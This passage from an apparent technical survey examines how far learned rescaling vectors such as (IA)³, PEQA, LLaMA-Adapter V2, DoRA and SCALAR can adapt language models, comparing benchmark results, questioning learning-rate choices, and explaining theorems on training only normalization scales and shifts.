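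They also used PARA to instruction-tune a model on UltraChat, a collection of about 770,000 generated conversations. It scored 7.21 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 47.4 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others, scored 7.13 and 46.5 percent. These results show that generated scales can compete with LoRA-style updates. They don't show that the scales need to depend on the prompt, because the test didn't include fixed (IA)³ vectors.

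### Training only the scales of a quantized model

Quantization saves memory by storing weights as small integers. In a common version, each row of a weight matrix has its own scale, and multiplying an integer by its row's scale gives the approximate weight. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Compressed Large Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEQA, which freezes the integers and trains only the scales.

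Suppose a row has the integers 3 and −5 and a scale of 0.1, so its weights are 0.3 and −0.5. Raising the scale to 0.12 changes the weights to 0.36 and −0.6, which multiplies the row's output by 1.2. PEQA therefore learns a rescaling vector for the output of every linear layer, even though its main purpose is to save memory.

Kim and colleagues trained LLaMA models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of commonsense and science questions, first without examples in the prompt and then with five examples. PEQA's models used 4-bit weights, and the others used 16-bit weights.

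| Model | Untuned (%) | LoRA (%) | PEQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no examples | 57.3 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13B, no examples | 60.4 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| 30B, no examples | 61.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 7B, five examples | 62.0 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| 13B, five examples | 65.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 30B, five examples | 68.6 | 71.4 | 68.6 |

With no examples in the prompt, PEQA improved the two smaller models about half as much as LoRA did and the largest just as much, while training roughly a sixth as many parameters. With five examples, LoRA improved every model, but PEQA improved none by more than 0.1 points.

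PEQA was at a disadvantage, however, because it also had to repair the damage from rounding the weights. On MMLU, rounding lowered the 30B model's accuracy from 57.4 to 42.1 percent, and PEQA brought it back up to 54.3. It recovered 80 percent of the loss even though changing one scale per row can't correct individual rounding errors. But because PEQA was also repairing this damage, it is hard to tell how much the trained scales helped the model follow instructions. Training them on the unrounded model would separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a run. They also used Alpaca's original training recipe without searching for a learning rate that suited PEQA.

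Quantization can also give each row several scales, one per group of weights. Training can then change the proportions of the weights within a row, which goes beyond rescaling a channel. With groups of 64 weights, the 7B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 5.84 to 5.64. Smaller groups also make the rounding more accurate, which may explain some of this improvement.

### LLaMA-Adapter V2

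Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, added a learned scale s and bias b to every linear layer of LLaMA:

y = s(Wx + b)

They also trained the normalization layers and a set of prompt vectors inserted into most of the blocks. In the largest version, which has 65 billion parameters, they trained 14 million parameters. PEQA has 6.8 million scales in the same model, one for each output channel of a linear layer. A scale and a bias per channel would come to 13.6 million, so the scales and biases probably account for nearly all of the trained parameters.

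Gao and colleagues trained this model on 80,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, then compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 80 questions. GPT-4 rated the model's answers better on 50 questions and gave them the higher total score. Gao and colleagues also showed results for Vicuna, a fully fine-tuned LLaMA, but Vicuna had 13 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether scales and biases can replace full fine-tuning.

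The previous version of LLaMA-Adapter, which trained only the prompt vectors and their gates, gave much shorter answers. Gao and colleagues credit the improvement to both the new scales and biases and better training data. Their result shows that a very small update can turn a large base model into a capable chatbot, but how much the scales contributed is unknown because the team never trained them alone.

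### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After instruction tuning, chat models usually go through preference training, in which they learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. Published tests of rescaling vectors in this setting are hard to find. RED isn't an example, because its models were trained only on top-rated answers.

There is more evidence on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They averaged accuracy over six sets of test problems:

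| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5 |
| (IA)³ | 22.3 |
| Normalization layers only | 41.8 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| DoRA | 46.6 |

Yin, Wu and colleagues conclude that methods that train only vectors lack the capacity to change how a model reasons, but this doesn't explain why (IA)³ cut accuracy almost in half from 40.5 percent. (IA)³ leaves the model unchanged when every multiplier is one, so a lack of capacity should have left accuracy near where it started. Training the normalization layers also learns rescaling vectors, and it didn't cause a similar drop.

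All methods used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for 1,024 steps. With an Adam-type optimizer, a multiplier could change by only about 0.01 in that time, which seems too little to do so much harm. An implementation error is a more likely cause, although nothing in the published results confirms it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what (IA)³ can do in reinforcement learning.

The best method, DoRA, combines LoRA with a trained vector of magnitudes, one per channel, so a learned scale may help alongside a low-rank update. But DoRA's four-point lead over LoRA could easily be chance. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compares methods on the newer Qwen3 8B with three random seeds each. On one set of hard mathematics problems, DoRA scored 74.4 percent with a spread of 10.9 points, and full fine-tuning scored 73.2 percent with a spread of 7.6 points.

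Reinforcement learning seems to have worked better with a different kind of scale. A weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ. Each part measures how strongly the input points in the direction vᵢ and writes the result in the direction uᵢ, with a strength σᵢ called a singular value. Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025), in *Transformer-Squared*, train a vector z that multiplies these strengths:

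W′ = Σᵢ zᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Sun and colleagues rescale weight matrices along the matrices' own directions instead of along channels. They train one set of vectors per subject, such as mathematics or coding, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behavior. At inference, the model first processes the prompt to determine which vectors suit it, then answers using those vectors or a mixture. Sun and colleagues report that the trained vectors consistently outperform LoRA with far fewer parameters.

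Ordinary fine-tuning seems to hardly change the singular values that Transformer-Squared trains. According to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the singular values of the query, key and value matrices by no more than 0.005, and mainly rotated the corresponding directions. The rotations may exaggerate how much the matrices changed, because a tiny change to a matrix can rotate two directions a long way if their singular values are nearly equal.

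## When does rescaling fall short of larger updates?

Liu and colleagues found that (IA)³ did at least as well as full fine-tuning when they trained it on a few dozen examples, starting from a model already trained on prompted tasks. With thousands of examples, it usually scores lower than LoRA, as it did in tests by RED's developers. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the gap ranged from nothing to 31 points. The widest gap probably arose because the experiment barely trained the rescaling vectors, but smaller gaps remain when each method gets a learning rate that suits it.

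### A benchmark of 27 datasets

In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on each of 27 datasets, using seven efficient methods but not full fine-tuning. Most scores are F1, which combines precision and recall; the rest measure accuracy, correlation or similarity to reference code. The table groups the datasets and averages the published scores.

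| Datasets | Untuned | (IA)³ | Normalization layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (8) | 65.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| SuperGLUE (7) | 61.3 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| Knowledge and common sense (6) | 53.9 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Mathematics (3) | 54.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| Code generation (3) | 28.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| All 27 | 56.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 |

LoRA's 27 scores on the benchmark average 77.9, which is 3.2 points higher than the average for (IA)³. The benchmark's summary lists 80.1 for LoRA, a lead of 5.4 points. That figure matches an average without APPS, a set of programming problems on which every method scored low, while the average for (IA)³ includes APPS.

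LoRA scored higher on 24 datasets, (IA)³ scored higher on two, and they tied on one. (IA)³ achieved 85 percent of LoRA's average gain over the untuned model. Part of both gains came from learning the expected answer format, since the untuned model scored 0.5 on QQP, where it only has to label two questions as duplicates or not.

The version of (IA)³ in this benchmark doesn't seem to be standard. It has 196,608 parameters, or 6,144 per block. The key and value vectors use 2,048 of those 6,144. The remaining 4,096 match the width of the residual stream, whereas a vector for the feed-forward neurons would need 14,336. So the third vector probably scales the feed-forward layer's output, which is what Hugging Face's library does when a user forgets to list that layer a second time.

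Llama's normalization layers have scales but no shifts, so training them is also a pure rescaling method. Liu and colleagues had found that training normalization layers did seven points worse than (IA)³, but they had used a shorter run and a lower learning rate for it. Here, with equal settings, it did 0.9 points better than (IA)³, which supports the suspicion that the different training settings caused much of the earlier gap.

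The same settings may not suit every method equally well. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 throughout, with a batch size of four and ten passes through the data. On CB, which has 250 training examples, training took about 560 steps. The learning rates over those steps add up to 0.014, which is roughly as far as a multiplier could move from one. LoRA led by 15.0 points on CB and by 11.6 on WSC, another very small dataset, and these two account for almost a third of its total lead. The two methods tied only on MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples.

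Short training can't explain the whole gap, though. MathQA has about 30,000 training problems, enough for the learning rates to add up to 1.7, and (IA)³ still finished 5.1 points behind. Small changes to the multipliers can also have a large effect, because many multipliers change together. On CB, such changes raised the score from 47.0 to 68.9, so it is a little less surprising that similarly small ones might have done harm in the reinforcement-learning test where (IA)³ nearly halved accuracy.

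Fine-tuning with either (IA)³ or LoRA made the model worse at GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Its score fell from 79.2 to 68.3 with (IA)³ and to 69.1 with LoRA. Belanec and colleagues suggest that the methods may train too few parameters to improve reasoning, but the score fell almost as far with LoRA, which trained 75 times as many parameters as (IA)³. The solutions in the training data may instead have been less useful than those the instruction-tuned model already wrote.

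(IA)³'s one advantage was that its scores varied least on average across repeated runs on mostly small datasets, while LoRA's varied more on CB and WSC.

### Program repair

The gap also depends on the model. In *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025) trained code models on about 129,000 bug fixes from Java projects. Each model had ten attempts at every bug in three benchmarks, and a bug counted as fixed if at least one attempt passed all the tests. The table shows the combined results for HumanEval-Java and Defects4J, which have 382 bugs in total.

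| Model | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-small, 60 million parameters | 14 | 99 | 86 | 60 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 64 | 100 | 179 | 141 |
| DeepSeekCoder, 1.3 billion | 166 | 144 | 206 | 195 |
| DeepSeekCoder, 6.7 billion | 196 | – | 216 | 214 |

Across eight models and all three benchmarks, LoRA beat (IA)³ in 21 of 24 comparisons. Its lead was large for the weaker models and almost disappeared for the strongest one. Full fine-tuning was best for CodeT5-small, which could repair almost nothing before fine-tuning, but it worsened the smaller DeepSeekCoder, which was already good at the task.

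The losses after three training passes help explain this. The fully fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder had overfitted badly, with a loss of 0.10 on its training data and 0.56 on unseen fixes. With (IA)³ the loss was 0.47 on both, and with LoRA it was 0.39 on the training data and 0.42 on unseen fixes. (IA)³ therefore fitted even the training data less well than LoRA did. Its loss on unseen fixes had also nearly stopped falling after the first pass, so limited capacity is a plausible explanation.

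However, Macháček and colleagues used the library's default settings for both methods, so a poorly chosen learning rate could have contributed to their results. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues, who trained on bug fixes phrased as instructions and found that (IA)³ outperformed LoRA on the larger DeepSeekCoder and two sizes of CodeLlama.

### Cancer staging

The 31-point gap comes from Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*. They adapted Llama 3 8B Instruct to classify properties such as tumor stage, tumor grade and hormone-receptor status from pathology reports. Small classifiers, trained along with each method, predicted these properties from the model's final activations.

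| Method | Parameters trained, including classifiers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 81,940 | 0.664 | 0.490 |
| (IA)³ | 606,228 | 0.673 | 0.512 |
| Prefix tuning | 213,012 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| LoRA | 13,713,428 | 0.981 | 0.976 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that rescaling activations lacks the capacity to adapt a model from general text to the specialised categories of oncology. Their other results make this hard to believe. Prefix tuning almost matched LoRA, even though it left every weight frozen and trained fewer parameters than (IA)³. Its parameter count corresponds to 32 trained vectors at the model's input. The frozen network could evidently do the task when given a trained prefix.

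The task also required less medical knowledge than it might seem, because each input included hints that a pattern-matching program had extracted from the report, such as a tumor stage written as "pT1c". Often the model only had to find the right hint and carry it to the position that the classifiers read. A simple keyword search reached an accuracy of 0.749, well above (IA)³'s.

(IA)³ performed so similarly to the frozen model that its vectors may hardly have changed during training. Shao and colleagues trained it for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the rate used in T-Few, and didn't search for a better rate.

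### Brain scans

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a better-tuned comparison. The study used Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. A trained readout converted the model's activations into predictions for 1,000 brain regions, which were scored by their correlation with measured activity.

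| What they trained besides the readout | Parameters | Correlation | Share of LoRA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.2907 | – |
| (IA)³ | 57,344 | 0.3127 | 62% |
| (IA)³, also inside the experts | 3.18 million | 0.3177 | 76% |
| Adapters | 8.52 million | 0.3190 | 79% |
| LoRA | 8.91 million | 0.3263 | 100% |
| Every weight up to the readout's layer | 20.3 billion | 0.323 | about 91% |

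Qwen3-Omni is a mixture-of-experts model, and the second version of (IA)³ also rescales the activations inside the model's many feed-forward networks. This used 55 times as many parameters and closed about a third of the remaining gap to LoRA.

The 57,344 multipliers recovered 62 percent of LoRA's gain with 0.64 percent as many parameters, not counting the readout's 52.3 million. They fell short of LoRA by 0.0136, about 18 times the difference that Ying and colleagues attribute to random variation between runs. Part of that shortfall isn't specific to rescaling, because adapters with nearly as many parameters as LoRA also missed a fifth of its gain.

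The small size of (IA)³ didn't make training faster. One step took 13.1 seconds, compared with 11.4 for adapters 149 times as large.

### Why multipliers need larger steps

Ying and colleagues tried six learning rates for (IA)³, from 0.0003 to 0.1, and 0.01 worked best. They used 0.0006 for LoRA, and report that (IA)³ would perform close to its worst at that rate.

They suggest numerical precision as a plausible reason. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If an activation is 1 and its multiplier is 1.003, the product rounds back to 1. Changes below about 0.4 percent can therefore disappear.

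Storing the multiplier in bfloat16 would be worse. Adding 0.0001 to 1 rounds back to 1, so the optimizer could repeat that step thousands of times without moving the multiplier. Keeping the multipliers in 32-bit precision lets small steps accumulate. LoRA avoids the problem because one of its matrices starts at zero, and bfloat16 can represent very small numbers. Rounding would explain the cancer-staging result, but Shao and colleagues don't report checking whether the vectors moved.

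Precision is probably not the only reason. If a channel has the value y, one step of an Adam-type optimizer at learning rate η on its multiplier changes the output by about η|y|. LoRA first compresses the input x to a few numbers, Ax, and each output channel then has one trained weight for each of those numbers. For a single example, the first step changes the channel by

η Σᵣ |(Ax)ᵣ|

Suppose LoRA has a width of 16, each compressed number has size 0.5, and y is also 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the multiplier changes the output by 0.0003 and LoRA changes it by 0.0048, sixteen times as much. With many examples the changes partly cancel, so the exact ratio means little, but LoRA has more parameters affecting each output.

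VeRA, which trains scaling vectors placed between two frozen random matrices, also fits this account. In *Direction or Magnitude?*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. VeRA's best rate was 25 times LoRA's on both commonsense questions and mathematics. VeRA's update has to start at zero to leave the pretrained model unchanged, so rounding near 1 can't fully explain why it needs such a high rate.

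### Gaps that disappear with tuning

Methods much more alike than LoRA and (IA)³ can still need very different learning rates. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. Lee and colleagues then tested plain LoRA and nine variants over a wide range of learning rates, and the best results for all ten were within one or two percentage points of each other.

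Their results for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. PiSSA is a version of LoRA whose thin matrices start from the main components of the pretrained weights. On mathematics problems, PiSSA scored 13.7 percent and LoRA 9.1 percent at a learning rate of 0.00002, but at 0.0011 LoRA scored 19.8 percent and PiSSA 15.5 percent. At their best rates, the two were nearly equal, with PiSSA at 20.7 percent and LoRA at 20.5 percent.

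Lee and colleagues trace these differences to the curvature of the loss. If the loss near its minimum is λθ²/2, where θ is the distance from the minimum, then a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The steps overshoot and grow when ηλ exceeds 2, and θ hardly changes when ηλ is tiny, so the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ. On one model, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's largest curvature and needed a learning rate ten times lower.

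The tests of the nine variants didn't include (IA)³, and their results don't imply that it would catch up with LoRA after tuning. All nine variants can change the directions of a layer's weights, which (IA)³ can't. With tuned learning rates, accuracy on mathematics and code also rose with LoRA's rank, so the size of the update mattered on those tasks.

The brain-scan gap is the best evidence that rescaling itself falls short, because Ying and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate. The gaps in program repair and on MathQA are weaker evidence, since those runs were long but not tuned. The gap on CB could largely come from too little training. The cancer-staging result provides almost no evidence about capacity.

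### Magnitude and direction

Rescaling keeps a channel's weight vector w on the same line, while a LoRA update Δw generally changes both its length and its direction. DoRA trains the two separately:

w′ = m (w + Δw) / ‖w + Δw‖

The fraction, which has length one, sets the direction, and the trained number m sets the length. DoRA's developers reported large gains over LoRA on commonsense questions, but in Lee and colleagues' tuned comparison on Gemma, DoRA's biggest advantage at any rank was 1.1 points. In Wen and colleagues' tests on eight sets of commonsense questions, DoRA scored 88.7 percent and LoRA scored 88.5. Training a separate magnitude seems to add little once training can change directions.

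It's less clear whether fixed directions are always a handicap. The change from merging a rescaling vector into a weight matrix, diag(l − 1)W, is also a sum over channels:

ΔW = Σⱼ (lⱼ − 1) eⱼ wⱼᵀ

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of channel j, and eⱼ has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. Training therefore learns one number for each of a fixed set of simple matrices. The limitation could be that there are too few numbers, or that these are the wrong matrices.

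Wen and colleagues tested how few numbers might be enough. They trained a rank-one LoRA update with 2.5 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, kept its directions, and replaced its magnitudes with a single newly trained one for each of the 196 adapted matrices. The model scored 88.7 percent on the commonsense questions, compared with 88.5 for the original update. With Llama 3 8B, 224 magnitudes gave 87.5 percent, compared with 87.2.

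Restoring the discarded magnitudes would reproduce the LoRA model exactly, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds. Training the 2.5 million parameters had already found the directions, which was the hard part. Still, the experiment shows that a tiny number of multipliers can be enough if they act on the right directions.

SCALAR, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, chooses its directions before fine-tuning. It runs 128 task examples through the model and finds the 16 directions that capture most of the activations entering each layer. It pairs each of these with many fixed random output vectors and learns one coefficient per pair:

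ΔW = s Σᵣ Σₕ γᵣₕ bᵣₕ aᵣᵀ

Here aᵣ is an input direction, bᵣₕ a random output vector, γᵣₕ a trained coefficient and s a fixed scaling factor. For example, suppose one input direction has the output vectors (1, 2) and (3, −1). Ignoring s, coefficients of 2 and 1 make the layer add (5, 3) for each unit of activation in that direction. Different coefficients can change the direction of the added vector. SCALAR trains only scalars, but it can give a channel new incoming weights, so it is closer to a compressed LoRA than to gating.

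On Llama 3 8B, SCALAR scored 86.9 percent on the commonsense questions with 458,752 coefficients and 87.3 percent with twice as many. LoRA with rank eight scored 87.4 percent, and full fine-tuning scored 88.0 percent. The standard (IA)³ would train 524,288 multipliers on this model, so a method with about as many parameters as (IA)³ can come within about a point of full fine-tuning when those parameters control more useful directions.

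These tasks may not need much adaptation, however. On Qwen2.5-7B, rank-one LoRA was only 0.2 points behind full fine-tuning, so the tasks are a weak test of where smaller updates fall short. The choice of input directions also mattered less than one might expect from SCALAR's design. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, directions from task activations gave 85.2 percent, those from the pretrained weights 84.4, and random ones 84.3.

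SCALAR's results suggest that the fixed channels limit (IA)³ more than its small number of parameters does, but Wen and colleagues didn't include (IA)³ in their comparison, so it isn't a direct test. A direct test would replace SCALAR's matrices with the channel matrices eⱼwⱼᵀ, keep the same layers and number of coefficients, and tune the learning rate for each version.

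## How much can a network compute by rescaling features it already has?

If a network with random weights becomes accurate through rescaling, earlier training can't be the reason. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, used such networks to measure what scales and shifts can do on their own. They froze all of an image classifier's weights, including those in the output layer, at their random starting values and trained only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Their deepest network correctly classified 82 percent of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

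### Training only BatchNorm

These networks use BatchNorm, which normalizes each channel separately over a batch of images and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. A ReLU usually follows, so the scale and shift can do more than gate channels.

The networks were ResNets, convolutional networks with a residual stream like a transformer's. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for networks of different depths and widths.

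| Layers | Width | Scales and shifts trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | standard | 1,120 | 48 |
| 110 | standard | 8,300 | 69.5 |
| 434 | standard | 32,500 | 80 |
| 866 | standard | 64,700 | 82 |
| 14 | 32 times standard | 35,800 | 73 |

Training all 1.7 million parameters of the 110-layer network gave 93.3 percent accuracy. Each doubling of the number of scales and shifts raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of points, and the gain was 18 percent larger when the extra channels came from depth instead of width.

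ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was much harder. The 50-layer network had the correct class among its five best guesses for 17 percent of images, and the 200-layer network did for 32 percent. Training the output layer as well raised the best five-guess accuracy to 57 percent, and the top guess alone was then correct for 32 percent of images. Training only the output layer gave the 200-layer network a five-guess accuracy of just 2.7 percent.

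Frankle and colleagues tested whether any small set of parameters would do as well by training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the channel's scale and shift. Accuracy never exceeded 56 percent on CIFAR-10 or, counting the five best guesses, 4 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they had to train 8 to 16 random weights per channel to match the scales and shifts. But small ResNets that learned their features from scratch, with about the same number of trainable parameters, beat scaling and shifting random features by up to 5 to 10 percentage points.

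The trained scales switched off many channels. In the 110-layer network, 27 percent of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4 percent after ordinary training, and setting these near-zero scales to exactly zero didn't affect accuracy. A quarter of the scales were negative, which reversed the sign of their channels.

Frankle and colleagues trained scales and shifts together, so their results don't show what either could do alone. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) trained only shifts. The network had one hidden layer of 32,000 neurons and fixed random weights, and the researchers trained a separate set of shifts for each of seven image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or items of clothing. On most tasks it did about as well as a network of the same size with all 25 million parameters trained.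 So shifts may account for much of the performance in the BatchNorm experiment too.

Williams and colleagues also proved that such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs if its hidden layer is wide enough. A sufficiently wide random layer contains, by chance, a near copy of every neuron in some smaller network that computes the desired function, and large negative shifts can silence the other neurons. The proof requires widths far larger than the experiments needed.

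### The limits of one hidden layer

Multipliers of zero can silence neurons just as well as negative shifts. With one hidden layer and a single output, a network with rescaled neurons computes

f(x) = Σᵢ lᵢ uᵢ relu(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i and uᵢ is its outgoing weight. Only the product lᵢuᵢ matters, so training the multipliers is equivalent to training the output layer on top of fixed random features. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that even multipliers restricted to zero and one are about as powerful, if the network is somewhat wider and its output can be multiplied by a constant.

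Random features are surprisingly bad at imitating a single new neuron. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed inputs, approximating a target of the form relu(w · x + b) with fixed random features can require the number of features or the size of their outgoing weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gradient descent can learn the same target easily if it can train one neuron's incoming weights. This is the many-dimensional version of a single rescaled layer's inability to move its kink.

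### What a second layer adds

Rescaling becomes more powerful when another layer follows, because that layer combines the rescaled channels. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two frozen channels:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

A neuron A in the next layer adds them and applies another ReLU. If x₁ is larger than the absolute value of x₂, both channels are active, and after rescaling A computes

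relu(l₁h₁ + l₂h₂) = relu((l₁ + l₂)x₁ + (l₁ − l₂)x₂)

With both multipliers at one, this is relu(2x₁), so A ignores x₂. The inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) both give an output of 4. With l = (0.5, −0.5) and every weight in the network unchanged, A computes relu(x₂) instead. It now distinguishes the two inputs, with an output of 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (2, −1).

A can have any pair of effective weights (p, q) if l₁ = (p + q)/2 and l₂ = (p − q)/2, but some pairs require a negative multiplier. If both multipliers are positive, p is greater than the absolute value of q, so rescaling can't make A independent of x₁. The formula also fails where one channel outputs zero. When x₂ is larger than the absolute value of x₁, h₂ is zero and A depends only on x₁ + x₂, whatever the value of l₂.

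Another neuron, B, subtracts h₂ from h₁. Its effective weights are (l₁ − l₂, l₁ + l₂), which are A's weights in reverse order. The two multipliers can therefore give either neuron any weights, but choosing one neuron's weights fixes the other's. Choosing all four effective weights freely takes at least four multipliers.

### Rebuilding any network from a random one

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*. Their target is any fully connected ReLU network with L layers of width d and weight matrices of norm at most one. They start from a random network with 2L layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d. With probability one, some choice of scales and shifts makes the random network's output match the target's exactly for every input of length at most one.

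The proof replaces each target layer with two random layers. In the simplest case, d = 1, suppose the target layer multiplies its input x by 0.6. The random weights are 0.5 in the first layer and −0.4 in the second, so the network computes

−0.4 · relu(0.5γx + β₁) + β₂

1. Choose the scale so that the product of all three factors is right: −0.4 × γ × 0.5 = 0.6, which gives γ = −3.
2. Choose a shift large enough to keep the ReLU active. The scaled input is −1.5x, which lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so β₁ = 2 works. The ReLU then has no effect.
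3. Remove the constant that the shift has introduced. The output so far is −0.4 × (2 − 1.5x) = 0.6x − 0.8, so β₂ = 0.8 leaves 0.6x.

The target's own nonlinearity, if it has one at this point, follows the second layer.

For larger d, the shifts again keep every ReLU in the wide layer active, and the scales must satisfy

W₂ Γ W₁ = W*

where W₁ and W₂ are the random matrices, Γ has the scales on its diagonal, and W* is the target matrix. Writing this out for the entry in row i and column j gives

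Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ γₖ (W₁)ₖⱼ = W*ᵢⱼ

Each entry of W* gives one linear equation in the scales. With d² channels in the wide layer, there are as many unknown scales as equations, so the system has exactly one solution unless the equations are redundant. Giannou and colleagues show that with random weights, the probability of redundancy is zero.

By the same argument, a second hidden layer overcomes the weakness of a single one. To imitate one ReLU neuron with 100 inputs, the random network has to match only 100 weights, so 100 active channels and one neuron in the next layer are enough on bounded inputs. That neuron applies the ReLU, and the multipliers set the direction it responds to.

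Rescaling doesn't save any trainable parameters here. A target layer of width 100 has 10,000 weights, and the random network needs 10,000 scales to reproduce it, plus two million frozen weights. If the target matrix has width d and low rank r, a random network of width rd is enough with four layers instead of two, so a target of width 100 and rank 4 would need a width of 400. Real language models are far narrower than the full theorem requires. The feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B have 14,336 channels for a residual stream of width 4,096, but the theorem would require 4,096², or about 16.8 million.

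Depth can replace the extra width. If skip connections feed a different part of the input into each layer, a random network of width d can reproduce one target layer with d + 1 of its own layers. The total number of weights stays about the same.

A chain of learned rescalings with fixed Fourier transforms between them can approximate any linear map, although the multipliers may be complex numbers. *Understanding and Training Deep Diagonal Circulant Neural Networks* (2019) gives a theorem that a product of 2n − 1 matrices, alternately circulant and diagonal, can approximate any n by n matrix as closely as desired. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix is rescaling. Multiplying by a circulant matrix is the same as applying a Fourier transform, rescaling, and then applying the inverse transform, a form that *CDFlow* (2025) uses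 to speed up computation. This uses n(2n − 1) multipliers in total, nearly twice as many as the matrix has entries.

### A solution can exist without training finding it

Giannou and colleagues prove that suitable scales and shifts exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Their proof relies on shifts to keep the ReLUs active, so it doesn't directly cover (IA)³, which has no shifts. It also doesn't extend to transformers.

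Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, extended the result to convolutional networks and nearly all common nonlinearities. Except for some unusual targets, the construction needs slightly less width because it also uses the scales of the second random layer. In the example with width 100, it needs 9,901 channels instead of 10,000. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, random networks were more accurate when Burkholz computed their scales and shifts from a trained target network than when the scales and shifts were learned by training. Failure to find good scales and shifts may therefore explain at least some of the gap to full training in the BatchNorm experiments.

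Frankle and colleagues used standard training settings without searching for better ones. Changing only the starting value of the shifts, from zero to one, raised the 866-layer network's accuracy to 84 percent on CIFAR-10 and the 200-layer network's from 32 to 37 percent on ImageNet. A higher starting shift lets more channels through the ReLU, which the proof also requires. The trained networks only partly resembled the proof's solution, because many of their channels were always active, as in the proof, but many others were always inactive.

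### Scale vectors in pretraining

Rescaling vectors also matter when all the weights are trained, though for a different reason. Most current language models normalize the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward layer and multiply the result by a learned scale vector. In one Llama-style model with about a billion parameters, these vectors contain 80,640 numbers, or 0.008 percent of the total. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 0.12 billion parameters without scale vectors. Its final loss was about 0.028 higher than with them, and it needed 1.4 times as many training tokens to catch up. Part of the increase came from an unsuitable learning rate, and tuning the rate for the model without scale vectors reduced the gap to about 0.015.

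The scale vectors don't let this model compute anything new, because a trainable weight matrix W directly follows each one and can absorb it. Some scales in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are exceptions, because these models also normalize queries and keys after their weight matrices, and no matrix follows to absorb those scales.

What the scale vectors change is how training proceeds. Let w be the column of W that carries one channel forward, so that the channel's effective weights are a = γw, and let a* be the values that would minimise the loss. In a simplified linear model, gradient descent with very small steps moves a at the rate a* − a if there is no scale. With a trained scale, the rate is

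da/dt = (γ²I + wwᵀ)(a* − a)

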